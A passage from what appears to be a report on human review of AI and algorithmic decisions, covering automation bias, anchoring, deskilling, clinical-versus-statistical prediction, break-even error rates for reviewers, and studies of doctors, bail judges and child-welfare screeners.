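| 50% | 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 9 | 53% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 15% | 0.07% |

A conscientious reviewer may let through 85 per cent of rare errors. When only one decision in 100 is wrong, most of her doubts will be unfounded, and acting on all of them would overturn many correct decisions. So when the supplier improves the software, reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

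An organisation that finds a 15 per cent hit rate unacceptable is treating a missed error as worse than a false override. If the stake in a wrong decision is ten times as high, the best hit rate rises to 51 per cent when 1 per cent of decisions are wrong. In 1,000 decisions, the reviewer would then correct about five of the ten errors and wrongly change about 16 right decisions. Managers should tell reviewers how many false overrides they will tolerate, because a reviewer who is criticised for each one will soon raise her threshold for overriding.

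### How the machine's answer anchors the reviewer

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. A triage nurse who sees the system's level 3 rating before she looks at a dizzy man may look for reasons to dismiss his grey face.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each one they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

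| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. Right suggestions may have raised scores, so the gap between scores after right and wrong suggestions may overstate how much harm the wrong ones did compared with no advice.

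*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2003 study that compared how accurately doctors read electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity, with and without computer advice. Correct advice made them more accurate, but when the advice was occasionally wrong, they were far less accurate than without it. In a 2004 study of mammograms, experienced doctors failed to overrule between 33 and 48 per cent of the computer's wrong advice.

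A recommendation can anchor reviewers without changing their overall accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that showing people a recommendation can shift how much evidence they want before deciding. They may make about as many mistakes as before, but different ones. The paper found that people using "hypothesis-driven" AI wanted about as much evidence as people working without AI.

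### Wrong advice from a chatbot

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses resist its bad advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or 12.5 minutes each, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources.

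The researchers offered half the doctors, chosen at random, the chatbot's unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

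| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The doctors in the second group also received three sound recommendations, which dilutes the effect of the flawed ones. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points means a loss of about 23 points per flawed recommendation. Using the chatbot was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants used it. The loss may therefore have been larger among those who read a flawed recommendation.

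Qazi and colleagues concluded that the errors had caused automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a special bias towards machines. A doctor might do just as badly after a wrong suggestion from a senior colleague or a misleading referral letter.

*Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions. But the trial offered both groups advice from the same chatbot and varied the quality of that advice, so it cannot show whether people rely on advice more because it comes from technology.

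Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving doctors identical recommendations, some right and some wrong, and telling half of the doctors that they came from a chatbot and half that they came from a colleague with the same track record. If wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points under either label, there would be no sign of a special bias toward the chatbot. If it lowered them by 14 points under the chatbot label and six under the colleague label, the eight-point difference would be the bias. Including a group that received no advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

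This would need a much bigger trial. If each doctor saw only one kind of advice, it would take about four times as many doctors, or roughly 176, to measure the difference between the two losses as precisely as Qazi and colleagues measured one loss. A hospital has reason to worry about the existing result whatever the explanation, since the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way. But warning doctors about machines may not solve the problem, particularly as these doctors had already taken a course on it.

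### An AI that gradually fails

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the wrong advice came in isolated cases. A system can also work well for months and then start to fail, for instance after a software update. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

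Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal and could replay them as often as they liked. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had scripted its answers to be right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

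Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others classified the sound themselves and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Researchers often recommend the second arrangement to protect against anchoring, and it also showed how well people did unaided.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, so the recordings had not simply become harder. From the second block on, participants did better than the AI alone but worse than they had done without it, because they corrected some of its errors and adopted others.

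In the last block, every AI answer was wrong and there were only two options, so participants were right exactly when they rejected the AI's answer. Accuracy and hit rate were therefore the same, and both averaged 58 per cent, little better than tossing a coin. Anyone who had noticed that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100 per cent by choosing the other option.

Few participants noticed that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned it, three from each group. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported a decline, ten of whom had seen the AI's answer first. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral.

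People who answered before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate overall as those who saw it first, but in the last block they did worse, at 52 per cent against 65 per cent. They had often been right at first and then switched. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Those who answered first did become less confident as the AI got worse, even though their unaided answers were no less accurate.

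Participants deferred too much, but they also rejected correct answers. In the first block, they would have scored 90 per cent by accepting everything, but they scored 81. They must therefore have wrongly overridden between about 10 and 21 per cent of the AI's right answers, depending on how often they caught its single wrong one. They had trouble recognising both right and wrong answers, which makes them closer to reviewer C than to reviewer B.

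The sudden collapse to zero makes the trial a poor guide to how often doctors would miss a milder fault. A real AI might fail more subtly, which would be harder to notice, but a real doctor could also examine the patient. All participants went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. But experience made no detectable difference, which counts against the explanation that the students pulled down the average.

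### Confident and wrong

Reviewers often cannot tell from their own confidence whether they have checked well enough. *Looks Fine to Me* followed its interviews about everyday AI use with an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks using a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits software. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test despite a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions.

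Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 defective tasks with usable results, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, or 79 per cent, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had not fixed the defect as when they had.

Most of these people had checked something, which makes the result more worrying than simple laziness would. The researchers traced how far each check got:

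| Stage reached | Tasks with a hidden defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required test | 65 |
| A check aimed at a particular requirement | 40 |
| Evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant then fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects without a targeted check. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, might not have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Participants missed the most defects before they had any such evidence, when they checked the code without asking what in particular might be wrong with it. In five tasks, they produced the evidence but misread it.

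Skill at the task mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they did not (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time went into the repair, so the difference does not show that slower checking would have caught the defects they missed.

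A visible failure seems to have made people more alert, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had failed its test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the researchers treat it as suggestive. The drop fits the rarity effect, because a reviewer whose last case was fine has a little less reason to doubt the next one.

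Two-thirds of the agent's programs in this experiment were faulty. Participants saw their results halfway through, and their hit rate rose from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second. In ordinary work, errors are rarer and nobody tells reviewers which ones they missed, so they have much less chance to learn.

### Does using AI erode skill?

Anchoring and deference affect how reviewers use their skill. Bainbridge's older worry was that they would lose the skill itself. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctors work.

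Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software. Doctors then used AI in some examinations and not in others. The researchers compared examinations done before the introduction with those done without AI afterwards.

The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

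The study cannot show that AI caused the fall. The researchers did not assign any centres to go without the software, so other changes at the same time, such as in workload or the mix of patients, could have contributed. The fall was also larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, but some of it may be chance, because an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Chance would explain the differences between centres better than the fall across all of them.

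A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

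| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with the software, but neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after its use. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often afterwards, five more often, and two about as often. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change among them.

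The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. That would not help a hospital that plans to keep using AI and relies on its doctors to catch what it misses. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

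Other evidence points away from a general decline. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after AI was introduced, though growing experience may have masked a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors and did not assign them randomly, so the difference could easily be due to the doctors themselves rather than their training.

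## Deciding when professional judgement should prevail

Keeping reviewers skilled is worth the expense only if their judgement adds something to the software's. Psychologists have argued about this since 1954, when the American clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. In about 20 studies, the formulas did at least as well as the experts.

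An organisation that uses both a formula and professional judgement still has to choose between them when they disagree. Grove and Meehl (1996) made this point in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, in reply to the common argument that an organisation can use both. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that she will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject her. Reviewers who can override software face the same choice when they disagree with it.

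### The case for the formula

Grove and Meehl describe an analysis of 136 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting things such as diagnoses, parole violations and success in training. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in eight. "Clearly better" meant a gap roughly the size of that between 60 and 50 per cent correct. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reports the full analysis and puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent. The eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' experience made little difference.

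Experts usually had more information than the formulas they were compared with. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their personality and interest tests and an eight-page form. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

People apply their own rules inconsistently. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements, then tested both on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

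How researchers score predictions also matters. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that if a formula and a professional have the same data and the score is an average, the formula wins almost by definition. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them will get worse. Predicting that nobody will get worse is right for 70 patients. A doctor who tries to pick out the 30 using only the record will be right for about 58. A hospital would probably count a missed deterioration as worse than a false alarm, but there would still be one best prediction for all 100 patients, so the doctor could do better only with information that is not in the record.

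### Broken legs

Meehl also gave the best-known example of such information. A statistical table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. No table could cover every such fact, because there are too many and each is rare.

Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice a decisive fact that a formula misses, such as a broken leg that will keep a professor from going to the cinema. But he wanted someone to count how often experts are right when they say a case is different, because they may treat a weaker fact as decisive. If the professor merely looks tired, his chance of going might fall from 90 to 75 per cent. His tiredness is relevant, but a reviewer who predicts from it that he will stay at home will be wrong three times out of four. A fact justifies an override only if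 it is strong enough to change the best decision.

In the invented hospital, the nurse's discovery that the dizzy man's blood pressure is normally 160 is close to a broken leg, because it is specific, easy to check and alarming. Her general unease about him is harder to assess, but work by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offers some help. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting experts' mistakes, while Klein had studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree, but agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the situation offers reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

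Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could detect infections in babies before blood tests did, although they could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they used, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Experts who make long-term political forecasts do not meet the first condition, and one large study found them no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers.

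An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she meets these conditions, because people feel sure when the evidence fits together, even if it is flimsy. Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An official who wrongly refuses a benefit and never hears from the claimant again may likewise take the silence as proof that the refusal was right.

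Expertise varies between tasks within the same job. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, so a job title is a poor guide to whether a particular override should be trusted. Organisations can help staff learn from their decisions, for instance by telling triage nurses what later happened to the patients they moved up or down the queue.

### The break-even error rate

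Even a skilled reviewer can add more errors than she removes. Suppose she corrects 60 per cent of the software's wrong decisions (her hit rate) and wrongly changes 5 per cent of its right ones (her false override rate). Here is what happens to 1,000 decisions:

| | 20 wrong at the start | 200 wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 12 | 120 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 8 | 80 |
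| Right decisions wrongly changed | 49 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 57 | 120 |

With accurate software, the review nearly triples the number of errors, because the reviewer could wrongly change 980 correct decisions and has only 20 wrong ones to fix. With poor software, the same reviewer prevents 80 errors. If each review takes six minutes, preventing each of those errors takes 75 minutes of work.

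Review starts to reduce errors when the corrections outnumber the false overrides. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this happens at:

break-even error rate = false override rate ÷ (hit rate + false override rate)

This reviewer's break-even error rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.7 per cent. Reviewer B in the previous section, who caught only 40 per cent of errors but changed just 0.8 per cent of correct decisions, would break even at about 2 per cent. Reviewer C, who could barely tell correct decisions from wrong ones, would break even at 43 per cent. When the software is accurate, a reviewer who rarely changes correct decisions is therefore a better choice than one who catches the most errors.

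The two mistakes seldom cost the same. Leaving a bleeding patient in the queue is far worse than seeing a healthy one early. To allow for this, multiply the hit rate in the formula by the number of times worse it is to miss an error than to change a right decision:

| Harm from a missed error, compared with a false override | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 14.3% |
| Equally bad | 7.7% |
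| Five times as bad | 1.6% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.8% |

When 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, the review in the first example is worthwhile if a missed error is at least 4.1 times as bad as a false override. Otherwise the reviewer would have to be more cautious about overriding decisions. If the two mistakes were equally bad and she still caught 60 per cent of errors, she could wrongly change no more than about 1.2 per cent of right decisions. But a more cautious reviewer would miss more errors, so the organisation should measure both rates again after she changes her approach. These calculations leave out the cost of the review, which raises the break-even point.

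### Child-welfare screeners and bail judges

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Staff used the score, together with what the caller said and the county's records, to decide whether to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong values, often a zero in place of the recorded value. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 referrals to see how staff dealt with the wrong scores.

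Staff were quite good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have had good reason, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

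Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. The software flagged the calls it rated riskiest, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating one. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged calls and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the software should have calculated, but even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child. The staff were also well placed to catch errors, because they could look up the records that the software had misread and had learned to do the job without a score. People who start work after such a system is in place may not do as well.

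A study of bail judges was much less encouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Software predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

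Judges who release fewer people will usually see fewer arrests, whatever their skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had been jailed until trial, so nobody could know how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could look at what happened when lenient judges released nearly everyone with similar scores, and estimate the rest from the trend across judges.

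At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more missed court dates and arrests than the software's would have, an increase of about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. Ninety per cent did worse than the software, and the other 10 per cent did better.

The better judges were no more experienced than the others. In a survey, they said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

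These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so the study provides little evidence about what a judge might learn by questioning the defendant. It also does not directly contradict the findings from Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that staff caught some errors, but not whether they caught more than they introduced. Angelova and colleagues compared the two, and an organisation needs that comparison before it gives reviewers the final decision. They cite similar results from hiring, where managers who more often overrode test recommendations hired worse employees.

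Having a person involved can still make people more willing to use software. In an experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict other people's maths scores from short profiles. The students could get advice from a statistical model or from other people, and knew that both were equally accurate. Two-thirds chose the model when they had to accept its answer, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

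The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to change advice that was badly wrong than advice that was slightly wrong, and when they did change it, they changed it by less. The students were not experts and had only a short profile to go on, so the result applies mainly to reviewers who have little more information than the software. Managers who add a human check to reassure staff or the public should test separately whether it improves decisions.

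### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it reports differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| People and AI together, compared with | Average difference |
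|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better |
| The better of people or AI alone | 0.23 worse |
| AI alone, where AI was the better of the two | 0.54 worse |
| People alone, where people were the better of the two | 0.46 better |

In two of the tasks, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People who identified birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the software. An organisation therefore cannot use the software's accuracy alone to decide whether to have a reviewer.

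These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and its difference from the earlier 0.23 could be chance. On average, then, newer AI has not made the combination better than the better of the two working alone.

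A medical trial produced more hopeful results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases to diagnose with help from a version of GPT-4. It was instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its answer with the doctor's and discuss the differences. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first. Others answered using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

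| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then used AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups improved significantly with the AI, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. In a 2024 trial with the same cases, an ordinary chatbot had not significantly helped doctors, although it scored very well by itself. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement since then to the way their system worked with doctors rather than to a better model. But their trial gives no evidence that the doctors added anything to the AI's answers.

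Stronger models have therefore strengthened the case for relying on the machine when someone has already written down all the relevant facts. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap on cases like these has probably grown. Better software also makes review less worthwhile, as the break-even example showed.

The shift is smaller when the important facts are not in the record. In the trial, someone had already examined each patient and chosen what to include, so the AI did not have to notice a grey face across a waiting room. Fewer facts are missing, though, now that software can read doctors' notes as well as numbers, as Recht points out. A person can still be a useful safeguard if the software suddenly breaks down, provided that she notices, but few people did in the heart-sound experiment described earlier.

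### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose the software makes fewer mistakes than any reviewer. There may still be reasons to let a person decide.

People who could lose their income or their freedom usually want to put their case to someone who can act on it. A conversation may bring out new facts, and many people also see it as a matter of respect, even if the decision stays the same. A hearing alone does not guarantee such a conversation. In the bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants appeared by video link for less than five minutes, and the judge had usually decided already and typically asked no questions.

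Professionals can also sometimes give reasons that the person affected can understand and challenge, which is an argument for relying on their judgement. But much of their skill is hard to put into words, which weakens this argument. The neonatal nurses could not at first explain how they recognised infections, while a simple points system can list exactly what it counted. A good explanation has to connect the rule to the facts of the case, and an expert's hunch does that no better than a score alone.

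The law sometimes gives officials discretion so that they can weigh things that no prediction covers. Software may predict that a jobseeker will miss another appointment, but that does not settle whether it is fair to stop the payments of someone who turned up four hours late. Bail decisions suit software unusually well because the judges could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues note that judges may pursue several aims at once when sentencing, so a tool that predicts only one of them cannot show that a judge who disagreed was wrong.

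Someone should answer for a decision that does serious harm. Requiring a person to sign off on the decision may not achieve this, because the software's recommendation can shield that person from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. One explanation is that judges expected less blame for a release that went wrong if the software had recommended it.

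Public pressure does not necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but missed court dates and arrests hardly changed.

Grove and Meehl would object that none of this excuses a less accurate decision. In their example, a patient asks how often an operation works and the doctor replies, "You are unique. Nobody is exactly like you." The patient would be right to insist on the figures. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks statistics do not apply to individuals, but it does not show how to decide when people disagree about what counts as a good outcome, or when fairness matters as well as the result. Recht makes a similar point about doctors and judges, who often consider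 benefits that the score leaves out.

These reasons support human judgement only if the reviewer has time to provide what they promise. The reviewer at the invented agency, with 43 seconds for each case, mostly cannot:

| Reason for having a person | What it takes | What 43 seconds allows |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the person | A conversation before the decision | Nothing |
| Giving reasons | Knowing the facts and how the rule applies to them | Repeating the software's explanation |
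| Using discretion | Knowing the circumstances and having power to act on them | An occasional exception, if the file makes it obvious |
| Answering for the outcome | Enough control to have prevented the harm | A name to blame |

The last row is the most troubling because a rushed reviewer can take the blame for a decision she had no real chance to change, while the managers who set her workload avoid it. If the agency cannot give her more time, it would be more honest to say that the software decides and to name the manager responsible.

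The agency does not have to offer everyone a full conversation, since most people who get what they asked for have little need to argue. If the software can approve applications but not refuse them, reviewers can spend their time on the people it would have turned down.

### Who should decide what

Splitting a decision into parts helps in choosing whether a person or a machine should make it. Penalising a jobseeker, for example, involves finding out what happened, deciding whether the excuse is reasonable, judging whether a penalty is fair and calculating the amount. Software can calculate the amount, but that doesn't justify giving it the other three parts.

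Software should usually decide when a clear rule settles the answer, or when the task is a prediction and reviewers have no useful information that the software lacks. A professional should decide when the law calls for discretion, or when the important facts are likely to come out only in conversation. The organisation should use both when each has something the other lacks.

| Decision | Who should decide | Why |
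|---|---|---|
| How much benefit is due on confirmed fortnightly earnings | Machine | Only arithmetic is left |
| Whether an applicant will repay a small loan, judged from the form alone | Machine | A reviewer would see the same form |
| Whether a penalty suits a jobseeker's circumstances | Professional | The law gives discretion, and the person may have more to say |
| How urgently a patient needs a doctor | Both | The nurse sees the patient, and the software weighs the readings consistently |

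One way to use both professional judgement and software is to have the professional collect the facts and the software combine them. Grove and Meehl point out that a formula can include a clinician's rating or a nurse's note. The triage nurse could record that the man had to hold his daughter's arm to stand, and the software could include this in its calculation. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that people and AI did better together when they divided the work, although other differences between the experiments might explain this.

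Some facts will always be too unusual for a form, so reviewers need to be able to override the software when such facts arise. The organisation can ask reviewers to name the fact behind each override, then count how often they were right. Grove and Meehl thought a supervised clerk could do this kind of counting, and that a few hundred cases would be enough to show how well a method works.

Some overrides are harder to check. If a judge detains someone whom the software would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. Assigning cases to reviewers at random helps, as it did in the bail study, but it requires many cases. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably tell which individual judges were good.

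Most organisations will learn more by comparing reasons for overriding the software than by ranking reviewers. A hospital might find that nurses are usually right when they override because of a patient's usual blood pressure, but no better than chance when they override because a patient seems anxious. It could then tell nurses not to override for anxiety alone, and add usual blood pressure to the triage form so the software can use it.

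## Designing the review step and testing that it works

To count good and bad overrides, an organisation needs to know what the reviewer thought before she saw the software's answer. The first design choice is therefore whether she gives her own answer before or after seeing the software's.

### Answering before or after the software

If the reviewer answers first, there are four possible outcomes when she and the software disagree and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses them to measure whether people rely on advice when they should:

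| Her first answer | The software's advice | Her final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | She resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | She followed bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | She accepted good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | She ignored good advice |

If a reviewer records an answer before seeing the automated advice and the two match, nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice. If she sees the advice straight away, the same is true whenever she ends up agreeing with it. Recording a first answer is therefore useful for measuring reliance, even if it doesn't improve the decision. As *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) points out, it also shows staff that someone is tracking how often they take the advice. This may change how they behave.

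It is less clear that answering first improves decisions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first, especially if it came with an explanation. But in the heart-sound trial, people who answered first did no better overall. The diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in total scores either, though it was too small to detect a gap much smaller than 10 points. Doctors in that trial who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

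That trial also found that when doctors answered first and gave their answers to the AI, its answers tended to match theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3 per cent when the AI had. The doctor may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. To prevent this, software used for a second opinion should store its own answer before it receives the reviewer's.

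*Beyond AI advice* tests a stricter separation. One person and the AI each judge the case alone. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated this method with more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and fake videos. In all ten, this method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The second person was needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

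If the reviewer's job is to catch the software's mistakes, though, the same results favour a single reviewer. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, people who received its advice kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time. The second person in the stricter arrangement rejected the wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time. The stricter arrangement did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases and people who received its advice often ignored it when it was right. An organisation that considers missed errors much worse than false overrides may therefore prefer a single reviewer who answers first and then sees the advice. This also takes less staff time. If a third of cases need a second person, a team that can do 240 reviews a day can cover only 180 cases.

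Under severe time pressure, it may be better to show the advice immediately, as the experiments with sick aliens suggested. An organisation can still ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the advice in a random tenth of cases, so that it has something to measure.

### What the screen should show

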